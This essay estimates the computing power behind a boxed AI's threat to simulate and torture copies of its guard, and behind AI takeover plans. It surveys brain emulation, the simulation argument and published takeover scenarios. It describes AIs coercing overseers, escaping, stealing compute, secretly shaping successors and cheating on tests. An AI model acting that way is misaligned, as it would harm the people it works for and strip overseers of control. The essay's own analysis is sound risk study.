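Nobody knows how much detail a working copy needs. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where an informal poll put the answer between the spiking network and the chemical model. The chemical model needs ten million times as much computing power as the spiking network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found that published estimates for replicating the brain's relevant activities range even more widely, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS.

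Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts on the narrower question of how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. His main method is to count signals. Max Tegmark's version multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and about one pulse per second, which gives 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes about one operation, matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Different assumptions about firing rates and the computation each signal requires give a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith finds plausible.

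Two other methods serve as rough checks. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Physics also suggests an upper limit. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith finds the reasoning behind this limit persuasive, though not conclusive. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

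Carlsmith also doubts the roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the spiking network. With 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and a thousand updates a second, it should be 10¹⁹, a tenfold difference that is small by the standards of this subject.

His own estimate covers only performance. He deliberately leaves out whether the system would be conscious, or would be the same person as somebody with a biological brain. A program that wrote Dave's emails perfectly could pass his test without being conscious, in which case it could not be tortured. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons). He estimates 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on the number of synapses. So 10¹⁵ is a reasonable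 central figure for matching a person's behaviour, but it could well be too low for a simulation that can suffer as a person does.

### What the threat would cost

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, a million copies running in real time need 10²¹ FLOP/s. About a million H100s, or 250,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, can supply that. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a single company already has the necessary computing speed.

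Simulating the thousand years of torture would take far more computation. A thousand years is about 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so each copy would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a million copies would take 3 × 10³¹. To finish within five minutes, the AI would need 10²⁹ FLOP/s, about two million times the combined speed of all the world's AI chips today. Even a single copy would need 10²³ FLOP/s to finish in that time, twice the world's present total.

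At the Rubin chip's efficiency, computing at 10²⁹ FLOP/s would also draw about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. All of that power would end up as heat in the box.

The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction:

| | 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for a million copies in real time | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10²³ FLOP/s |
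| H100s needed for that speed | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Real-time copies on a 100-megawatt data centre | 16 million | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| Total for a million copies, a thousand years each | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Speed to finish in five minutes | 10²⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁹ FLOP/s | 10³¹ FLOP/s |
| Multiple of all the world's AI chips | 20,000 | 2 million | 200 million |

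Whether an AI could run a million copies in real time depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing power a brain requires. Under every estimate in the table, the AI could not torture them all for a thousand years before Dave reaches the switch.

The threat is hard to carry out mainly because of its deadline. If the AI waited until after it had taken over the world, as one of Armstrong's commenters suggested, today's entire stock of AI chips could run the simulations in about twenty years, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

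A bluff would take much less computing power. For Dave to doubt whether he is outside the box, the copies need only live through the same five-minute conversation. Simulating this for a million copies takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which a 100-megawatt data centre could do in about half an hour by running them in batches. Simulating the torture takes a hundred million times as much computation, but an AI could frighten Dave without doing it, since he has no way to check.

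These figures count only arithmetic, and memory is probably the tighter limit. Today's AI chips have very little memory for their speed, though Bostrom thought memory would be no more of a constraint than processing power. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Even the roadmap's 50-terabyte model would fill the memory of more than 600 H100s, although one is fast enough to run it. Copies of one person could share the wiring diagram, which takes up three of the five bytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow per connection. The other two bytes record the connection's strength and current state, which change as each copy has its own experiences. Even with the diagram shared, a million copies would need the memory of 250 million H100s, over ten times as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The AI could keep most of the copies on disks and run a few at a time, but then the copies wouldn't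 run in real time.

Memory has already been a problem. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took fifty days. He couldn't store the connections, so the program regenerated them each time it used them.

### What computing power can't replace

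Izhikevich's trick of regenerating connections from a formula on demand works only for made-up connections. Dave's connections depend on his genes and everything that has happened to him, so somebody has to record them. Several of Armstrong's readers raised this objection when they asked how an AI could copy Dave through a text terminal.

Even on generous assumptions, a short conversation would give the AI far less information about Dave than the brain model contains. The essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits per second. At that rate, five minutes of conversation would tell the AI about 3,000 bits about Dave, while the 50-terabyte brain model contains 4 × 10¹⁴ bits.

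Many of those bits may describe what Dave shares with everyone else, or make no difference to how he thinks. It might be fairer to compare the conversation with what he has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate, based on memory experiments, that people store about 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime. The conversation would supply two millionths of that.

A very intelligent AI could infer a great deal about Dave from a short conversation, such as his education and perhaps his mood. But an immense number of possible guards would have typed the same words. With more chips, the AI could simulate more of them, but it still couldn't tell which one was Dave.

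A detailed enough brain scan would supply the missing information, but nobody can make one. The established way to map a brain's wiring is to preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under an electron microscope, so Dave's brain could be mapped this way only after his death. The roadmap estimates that the images of one human brain would take up about a billion terabytes, even after compression. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

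A wiring map isn't enough either. Researchers have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The computation is trivial by current standards, but the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. Hardware is no longer the main obstacle for the coarser models. A thousand H100-equivalents provide the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that the roadmap's spiking network needs, and would cost at most $50 million a year at the price Anthropic agreed to pay for its Memphis data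 centres. An AI could speed up the research, but it would need microscopes, laboratories and brains, which it can't get through a text terminal.

So the AI in the box can't make perfect copies of Dave, and its threat can't rely on the real Dave deciding whatever his copies decide. But Dave might still doubt that he is outside the simulation. Bostrom argues that if most minds of a certain general type are simulated, and you have no evidence about whether yours is, you should think that it probably is, even if the minds all differ. The AI could invent a million guards, give each a different childhood and put each in front of a terminal. Each guard would remember his own life and might take those memories as proof that he was real, so Dave can't prove that his own memories are real by consulting them, even though they are.

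This version still requires the AI to know how to build a working human mind, though not Dave's in particular, and nobody knows how to do that either.

### A world that only has to look right

The copies also need surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. The figure is that low because people are easy to fool. In one experiment they cite, people accepted changes of 20% in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and 3% when they were.

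The roadmap says the surroundings need a minuscule fraction of the computing power the brain needs. That is true if the brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more. If the brain takes 10¹⁵, the surroundings add roughly a third to a half, and if it takes 10¹³, Dave's guardroom needs more computing power than his brain.

Bostrom argues that a simulation of all human history could save computation in the same way. He agrees that simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible, but argues that a simulator needs only enough detail to keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent the stars by the few properties that astronomers can observe, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody is about to look. If someone notices a mistake, the simulator can edit their memory, or go back a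 few seconds and run the simulation again.

Most of the computing power would therefore go to simulating brains. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He gives the result as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but it is about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. The error doesn't affect his argument, which concerns civilizations able to turn planets into computers. He cites a rough estimate by Robert Bradbury that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations per second. At that speed, simulating every brain in human history would take at most a few hundred-thousandths of a second.

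For an AI limited to the chips that exist, the same job would take roughly ten thousand to ten million years.

The rule about leaving things out doesn't apply to computers inside the simulation, because the simulated people can check their results. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that simulating the machines might one day take more computing power than simulating the people. This may happen soon. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each need 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 160 times the combined speed of the world's AI chips. If that speed keeps tripling every year, it will exceed what the brains need in under five years. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain, the chips already need more than half as much computing power as the people. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators could step in when a simulated civilization used too much computing power, or end the simulation.

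*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) argues that simulations that need little computing power should greatly outnumber those that need a lot, but may have more glitches. The glitches are harmless if the AI only wants to keep the inhabitants convinced that their world is real and can patch its mistakes. They matter if the AI wants to forecast the real world, because a detail it invented to satisfy the inhabitants may not match reality.

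### The whole Earth, exactly

To simulate the Earth exactly, a computer would have to calculate everything on the planet, whether or not anybody was looking. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, worked out the energy this would take. He began with the holographic principle, an idea from black hole physics that the surface area of a region of space limits how much information the region can contain. For the Earth, the limit is about 10⁷⁵ bits.

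He then multiplied this by the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit at the temperature of deep space, where that minimum is lowest. The result is 2.6 × 10⁵² joules, which he compares to converting all the stars in a globular cluster into energy. That only sets up the simulation, and every further step in time takes about as much energy again. Simulating the visible universe would require about 10³⁰ times the energy it contains.

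Vazza also tried a coarser Earth. Neutrinos from distant galaxies pass through the planet, and detectors have recorded some with very high energies, so he required enough detail to model these particles everywhere. This version needs only about 10⁵¹ bits, and storing them takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But the simulation would have to advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even if the computer were a black hole, which is about the fastest computer known physics permits, simulating one second would take between 14 million and 100 million years.

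Vazza presents this as a refutation of the idea that we live in a simulation run from a universe like ours. Bostrom replies that it misses the point, since a simulation only has to include enough to seem real to the people inside. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay that presents their case to general readers, compares the world to a video game that draws only what the player can see. According to the essay, Vazza answers that simulating shared experience would quickly become as demanding as simulating a whole planet once people started doing physical experiments.

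Bostrom's argument is stronger than Vazza's. A neutrino detector produces a modest amount of data, and a simulator could invent plausible readings without tracking particles through the Earth's core. But Vazza's figures are still relevant to an AI that would simulate an exact copy of the planet to predict what will happen on it, because invented readings are no use for that.

Vazza's highest figure for the Earth still overestimates what such an AI would need. The holographic limit is the most information that could fit into a region before it collapsed into a black hole, and the Earth holds far less. A less demanding simulation would track the planet's 10⁵⁰ or so atoms. At the roadmap's allowance for single molecules, which is a thousand operations per update and 10¹⁵ updates a second, this would take 10⁶⁸ FLOP/s. Bradbury's planet-sized computer would need more than 200 million times the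 age of the universe to simulate one second. It would also need the starting position of every atom, which nobody could measure.

Energy limits matter much less for simulated people. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased only one bit, the AI could carry out its whole threat, simulating a million copies for a thousand years each, on the electricity that a 100-megawatt data centre uses in fifteen minutes. Real operations erase many bits, so the true minimum is higher, but today's chips use about 200 million times the one-bit minimum per operation. Physical limits are far from ruling out computers that could carry out the threat, though nobody knows how to build them.

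### What an AI could run, and when

Today's hardware is powerful enough to predict what people will say. If the coarser models work, it is also fast enough to run at least thousands of brains in real time, but that speed is of no use until someone can scan a brain and build a model that behaves like it.

No quick route to more computing power would make the five-minute version of the threat possible. An AI might get forty times as much computing power within a year if its developer cooperated, but it would need two million times the world's current stock. The world will reach that level in about thirteen years if its stock keeps tripling every year, or in twenty-one if it doubles every year. Better software could make the threat possible sooner only if emulating a brain took far less computing power. To finish in five minutes on the world's current chips, each copy would have to run on 5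 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a home computer in 2000.

Simulating all of human history within a year would take roughly ten thousand to ten million times the world's present stock of AI chips. The world would reach that in about 8 to 15 years if the stock keeps tripling every year, or 13 to 23 years if it doubles every year. An exact simulation of the Earth is probably impossible for any AI, no matter how far it gets past the self-improvement threshold.

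## How much computing power a destructive plan would need

Step 4 also mentions a destructive plan, in which an AI takes control of the world from people or kills most of them. Such a plan has three parts. The AI has to figure out what to do and keep thinking as things change. It has to learn by experiment whatever it can't work out by thinking. And somebody or something has to act in the physical world, for example by running laboratories, moving goods or building machines.

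Only the thinking in a destructive plan depends mainly on computing power. The amount of thinking is the number of copies of the AI, multiplied by the speed of each copy and the time they run. More chips allow more copies, but they don't speed up physical steps such as waiting a month for concrete to harden.

### A month of thinking

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the output of GPT-5, a model from 2025, with the work of people. It estimates that OpenAI was running its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. (This is well below their peak speed, as is normal for chips that serve customers.) The same method works for a single data centre the size of Colossus 1, the Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents:

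1. The data centre performs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the data centre could produce 10 to 60 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also worked from the number of messages that ChatGPT sends. Its combined estimate, scaled to this data centre, is about 12 trillion.
3. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. If GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as a person's, the data centre could do the work of 50 million people.
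4. They are probably worth less. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, the data centre could do the work of 1.5 to 15 million people.

Combining the two comparisons, Epoch AI reached a median estimate that all of OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 7 million people. At the same rate, the data centre could do the work of about 4.4 million, or about 360,000 person-years of work in thirty days. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total, who would need 36 years to do as much.

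Epoch AI's 90% interval, scaled in the same way, is wide, running from about 20,000 to 15 million person-years a month. A rougher estimate based on prices gives a similar result. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the data centre would do the work of 1.8 million people.

A month of this thinking takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far less than the larger simulations would need:

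| Task | FLOP | Compared with the month of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Put a million simulated guards through a five-minute conversation | 3 × 10²³ | 600 times less |
| Think for 360,000 person-years | 2 × 10²⁶ | |
| Simulate a million people for a thousand years each | 3 × 10³¹ | 150,000 times more |
| Simulate every brain in human history | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 50 million to 50 billion times more |

Nobody knows how much thinking a takeover would require. But even ten million person-years of thinking would take only about 1/6,000 of the computation needed for the torture that Armstrong's boxed AI threatened to simulate.

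The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives an example of a ten-trillion-parameter model running on imagined future chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Since a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, the slow copies think about five times as fast as a person and the fast ones about 160 times as fast. The fast copies produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but they are better for problems in which each step depends on the last. If the model's tokens are as useful as a person's, one fast copy does a year of a person's working thought in 18 hours, while a slow copy takes about three weeks.

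All these figures measure how much thinking AI can do, but a plan also depends on how good that thinking is. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already running the equivalent of 7 million workers in 2025. No takeover followed, although most of that capacity was used to answer customers' questions. If one copy of GPT-5 can't make a workable plan for taking over the world, a million copies may not be able to either. A shortage of chips for running AI probably isn't what has prevented such a plan so far.

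### What the published scenarios assume

Three well-known stories about AI takeover are detailed enough to show what their writers assumed about compute and which parts of a plan need chips. They are not evidence that a takeover would work.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable. Sable runs on 200,000 AI chips for sixteen hours and thinks more than a trillion thoughts, each a list of 16,384 numbers. If each list counts as one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes these figures.

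The amount of compute Sable uses isn't unusually large. If its chips are roughly as powerful as H100s, they amount to about 1% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and about a ninth of what OpenAI was using. The data centre in the example above would do about 8,000 person-years of thinking in the same sixteen hours.

The book assumes more about software. Sable remembers what it learns, reasons in numbers that people can't read, and gets better the more chips it runs on, like 200,000 brains that share their memories. The video version drops all three assumptions, and its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, as current models do. AI in Context made some of these changes to keep the story simple and to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

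*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in 2025, involves much more compute. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and its AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In Dean's compute forecasts for the scenario, the company runs 300,000 copies of its AI at the start of 2027 and 600,000 faster ones at the end. The copies then use the equivalent of a million H100s, only 6% of the company's compute. OpenBrain doesn't give them more because it already has plenty of researchers but not enough compute for their experiments.

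The forecast has been fairly accurate so far about the world's chip supply. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated around 20 million.

In the bad ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 but doesn't kill people until 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that it spends the two years in between building robots, power plants and chip factories. It is in no hurry because people already depend on it and are very unlikely to take back control, and it wants to be sure its machines will keep running without them. Running the AI on more chips would hardly shorten this wait.

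The scenario's writers have since revised their forecasts several times, in both directions. When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028. He later moved it to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The group also changed its model to include the time companies need to train new AIs with better methods, which makes a very fast explosion less likely. A slower explosion would leave a longer period in which AI is very capable but not yet superintelligent.

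Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* gives compute the largest role. An AI called Clippy emerges by luck from an experiment about a hundredth the size of the largest training runs. It escapes, steals money and rents every cloud computer it can find, which multiplies its compute more than a hundredfold. It then takes over about a billion ordinary devices, for an increase of more than ten thousandfold. Within a week it has trained a successor that matches or exceeds the best human minds at almost everything.

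Clippy couldn't rent that much today. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay for its Memphis data centres, the $50 million Clippy spends an hour would rent nearly 9 million H100-equivalents, or more than two-fifths of all those sold by the end of 2025. Their owners have already promised most of them to other customers. Training a large model on ordinary devices is also very hard, because their connections are slow. Gwern solves this by having Clippy discover a training method that finishes decades of work in days, so the story depends on a large software breakthrough as well as stolen hardware.

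Clippy needs all this compute to become smarter, but it escapes before it has gained any.

### Why thinking may not be enough

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is about how AI could help people, but it also discusses what intelligence can't do quickly. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tries to work out how much difference it would make. He borrows the economist's idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. Extra intelligence helps a great deal with some tasks, but with others it soon stops helping because something else is in short supply.

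He discusses five such limits. Experiments take time, and the data that a problem requires may not exist. Some systems are too complex for anyone to predict well. People may refuse to cooperate, or laws may require them to approve each step. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which nothing can break.

Suppose a project requires a hundred person-years of thinking and twenty experiments, each of which takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before. If the thinking can be divided among all its copies, the data centre in the example above would finish it in about twelve minutes. A data centre twice the size would finish it in about six, but the experiments would still take forty weeks.

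Amodei guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year. By the same reasoning, an AI whose plan depended on ten years of ordinary laboratory work might need a year to carry it out, and people might discover the plan in that time.

The need for testing may be an even bigger problem for a takeover. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra describes Arvind Narayanan's view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to test self-driving cars in real traffic because they learn from the cars' failures. An AI can't practise taking over the world in the same way. It could rehearse parts of the plan, but a failed attempt might alert everyone and end its access to computers.

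The AI also needs people for as long as its chips depend on them. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, which come from an economy that the plan might wreck. An AI with a long-term goal, such as making paperclips for the next billion years, needs its hardware to keep running after the attack. This matters less for an AI that only wants to cause damage, or one that follows the orders of a person who does.

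The AI would also face opponents with AI of their own. If they had ten times as many chips, the data centre's 360,000 person-years a month would be less impressive. Lifland thinks escape looks worse for an AI when several companies have capable systems, because the others could help watch for it. But defenders with more compute may not use it in time. In Gwern's story, the government has a far larger AI, split into many small parts so that people can check its work. It concludes that the staff should press the emergency button, but they run it again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it before they finish.

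### Recruiting people, waiting and choosing easier plans

Amodei thinks a hostile AI could be dangerous despite these limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that such a system may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

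In his earlier essay, Amodei also points out that intelligence can get round many limits given enough time. A scientist who can't speed up one kind of experiment may invent a faster one. Readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong thought he had still underestimated this. One doubted that anyone could be confident a bottleneck would hold against many times more thought than civilization has spent on any subject. Another suggested that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. That would cut the forty weeks in the example to at most four, but only after someone had built the robots.

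A shortage of data might not delay the AI for long either, because it could collect what it needed in a few months with the data-efficient learning algorithm that Forethought describes. This applies only to an AI that has already been through a software intelligence explosion. One that hadn't would need more data and would collect it more slowly.

Recruiting people is easier, because it requires no new technology. Amodei expects AI to direct human researchers much as a senior scientist directs students, and a hostile AI could do the same with people who didn't know its purpose. In *AI 2027*, the company and then the government trust the AI with more and more decisions because it makes them well. By staying where its developers put it, the AI gets laboratories, factories and soldiers as well as chips, without having to recruit anyone.

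Lifland thinks this is usually a better plan than escape, because an escaped AI couldn't take over many chips without somebody noticing and would fall behind the AIs inside the companies. He also says the leading companies control most of the chips, although Epoch AI estimates that others held much of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An escaped AI would still have to get past the chip owners' security teams.

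An AI that can wait can get past most physical limits. If the factories it needs take three years to build, it can let people build them. But waiting is risky if the AI's developer may replace it within months. In *AI 2027*, the AI deals with this risk by secretly making sure that its successor will serve its interests. Lifland guesses that the AI puts at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted effort into this as human researchers could, but he isn't sure how hard the task would be. An AI that couldn't control its successor would have more reason to try to escape early, even if it would probably fail.

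An AI could also choose a plan that needs less computing power. As Lifland puts it, "you don't need to foom". An AI might already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and then bargain with the survivors to keep its machines running. It could then skip most of the industrial build-up, though it would depend on the people it had just attacked. Lifland puts the chance that a hostile AI that took over would kill everyone below 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

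Amodei's limits also slow a helpful AI more than a destructive one. He notes that a well-behaved AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to get results sooner. Destruction is also easier than construction, because a power station works only if thousands of details are right, and an attacker can stop it by making one of them fail. An attacker's advantage is smaller if it is an AI that wants to rule the world afterwards, since it needs the power stations too.

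### Two very different requirements in step 4

A destructive plan would need far less computing power than a simulation, although Step 4 assumes the same abundance of compute would make both possible. To carry out Armstrong's simulation threat in five minutes, an AI would need about two million times the world's present stock of AI chips. For planning, a single existing data centre could do hundreds of thousands of person-years of thinking in a month. Beyond that, a destructive plan would mostly require time, access and people's cooperation, which more chips can't easily replace.

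Compute matters more for creating a dangerous AI than for running one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's new data centres can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, about fifty times the compute needed for the month of thinking. The developer funds that training for its own reasons, long before the AI has any plan.

So an AI could be dangerous, and might even do enormous damage, without having crossed the self-improvement threshold. It would have to be good enough at planning, persuasion and technical work, but its developers could achieve that through ordinary progress, with new chips and human researchers. The best evidence for this is still indirect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together to break into the company's servers without first improving themselves, but taking over a country would be much harder. *AI 2027* and Gwern's story both rely on an intelligence explosion to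 make a takeover possible. Without one, an AI would probably have to move more slowly, which would give people more chances to stop it.

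## Why an unfriendly AI might come first, and why it might not

Step 5 of the argument introduces a race between friendly and unfriendly projects, and many people who wrote about it feared that the unfriendly side would win. A friendly AI has to be capable, because a weak one couldn't protect anybody from a powerful unfriendly rival. It therefore has to meet every condition that a capable unfriendly AI meets, and its goals also have to be good for people, so a project that ignores this extra requirement has less to do.

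That is hard to deny, but it decides the race only if the two projects are otherwise equal. Let s be the extra work that friendliness requires, as a fraction of the work of making the AI capable. The careful project finishes first if

(its speed) / (its rival's speed) > 1 + s

Suppose capability takes five years of work and friendliness adds 20%. At equal speed, the careful project finishes a year after its rival. If it works one and a half times as fast, it finishes a year before. Tadepalli applied to Anthropic an equation in which the pace of software progress rises with research compute to the power 0.45. By that equation, a project with as many researchers as its rival could make up for 20% more work with about 1.5 times its rival's research compute. If friendliness doubled the work, it would need about 4.7 times its rival's compute.

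Nobody has measured s. It would be close to zero if whatever makes an AI capable also made it friendly. The argument assumes that this doesn't happen, usually on the grounds that a clever system could have any of a vast number of goals, few of them good for people. An AI would then be very unlikely to have good goals if its makers never worked on them. This reasoning is weaker for an AI that learned from human writing and human approval than for one whose goals were chosen at random. Today's models plainly contain a lot of information about what people want, but this doesn't show that they share people's goals, since a con artist also knows what people want.

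At the other extreme, friendliness may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. In that case a careful project could have ten times the compute and still be stuck.

### Fast computers and crude methods

In his 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand about minds to build one. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error, with no understanding at all, and somebody with enough computing power could try the same thing. More computing power therefore makes AI easier to build, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why it would also make friendliness easier to achieve.

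Crude methods also produce results that are hard to understand. A program that searches through billions of candidates and keeps whichever performs best finds something that works, but nobody knows why it works or what it will do in a new situation. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people later invented contraception.

Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought faster computers would bring AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it, and would lower the skill needed to build it. They might also encourage brute-force methods, whose results are harder to control than a carefully engineered design. Cheap hardware could also let small projects compete with large ones, so more people could make the fatal mistake. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* raised the same worry in proposing a "shield AI", which it said might be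 worth the risk because the world was already full of irresponsible people tinkering with AIs meant to improve themselves.

Yudkowsky was right about the methods. Training a model takes enormous computing power and little theory of how minds work. Nobody designs the finished model the way engineers design an engine, so researchers have to study it afterwards to find out how it works.

He was less right that computing power does nothing for friendliness. Developers use computing power to train models to behave well, to test them, and to run other models as monitors. People dispute whether this produces friendly AI or only well-behaved AI, but a company with few chips couldn't do much of it.

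Bostrom's worry about small projects doesn't fit 2026, when five companies own most of the world's AI compute and chips are scarce. One reader of the 2010 post predicted that small groups would probably lose to larger ones with funding, training data and fast machines. The economist Robin Hanson gave another reason to doubt that a small project would win in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

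A small, reckless group with few resources is therefore unlikely to build the first AI that crosses the threshold. It may well build one after a few others have, because better software keeps reducing the compute needed to match an older model. That matters a great deal if the first AI to cross the threshold doesn't settle the outcome.

### What customers pay for

An optimistic reply to the extra-conditions argument is that customers already pay for the extra work. The reader of the 2010 post who wanted the white hats to have more money thought that they already did, because consumers were choosing them. Customers want an AI that does what they ask, so a developer that ignored this would have less money for chips.

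Developers have a commercial reason to fix bad behaviour that customers can see. An agent that fakes its test results is a bad product, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But an unfriendly AI that behaved well as long as people could switch it off would sell just as well as a friendly one. The market therefore puts no pressure on developers to ensure that an AI would still behave well once people could no longer switch it off, which is what matters most in a takeover.

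The methods overlap as well as the incentives. A newly trained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. The best early evidence that this training is worthwhile came from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A project that skipped the training would have had a worse product even with a model more than a hundred times as large.

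Developers use the same stage of training to make models safe. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a post about Google's models, calls supervised fine-tuning a high-leverage place to intervene on both safety and behaviour. This helps the careful project, which loses little time by doing work its rivals have to do anyway. It is less reassuring about the model's goals, because the training rewards answers that look good to a judge, and a model whose goal is to help people will mostly give the same answers as one whose goal is high ratings.

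AI could also do alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. If a software intelligence explosion produces a million AI researchers, a careful company could assign half of them to alignment. But AI does best on tasks where somebody can check the answer. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Checking whether a new training method gave a model good goals is much harder than checking whether a program runs faster, which is easy, so automation may speed up capability research more than alignment research.

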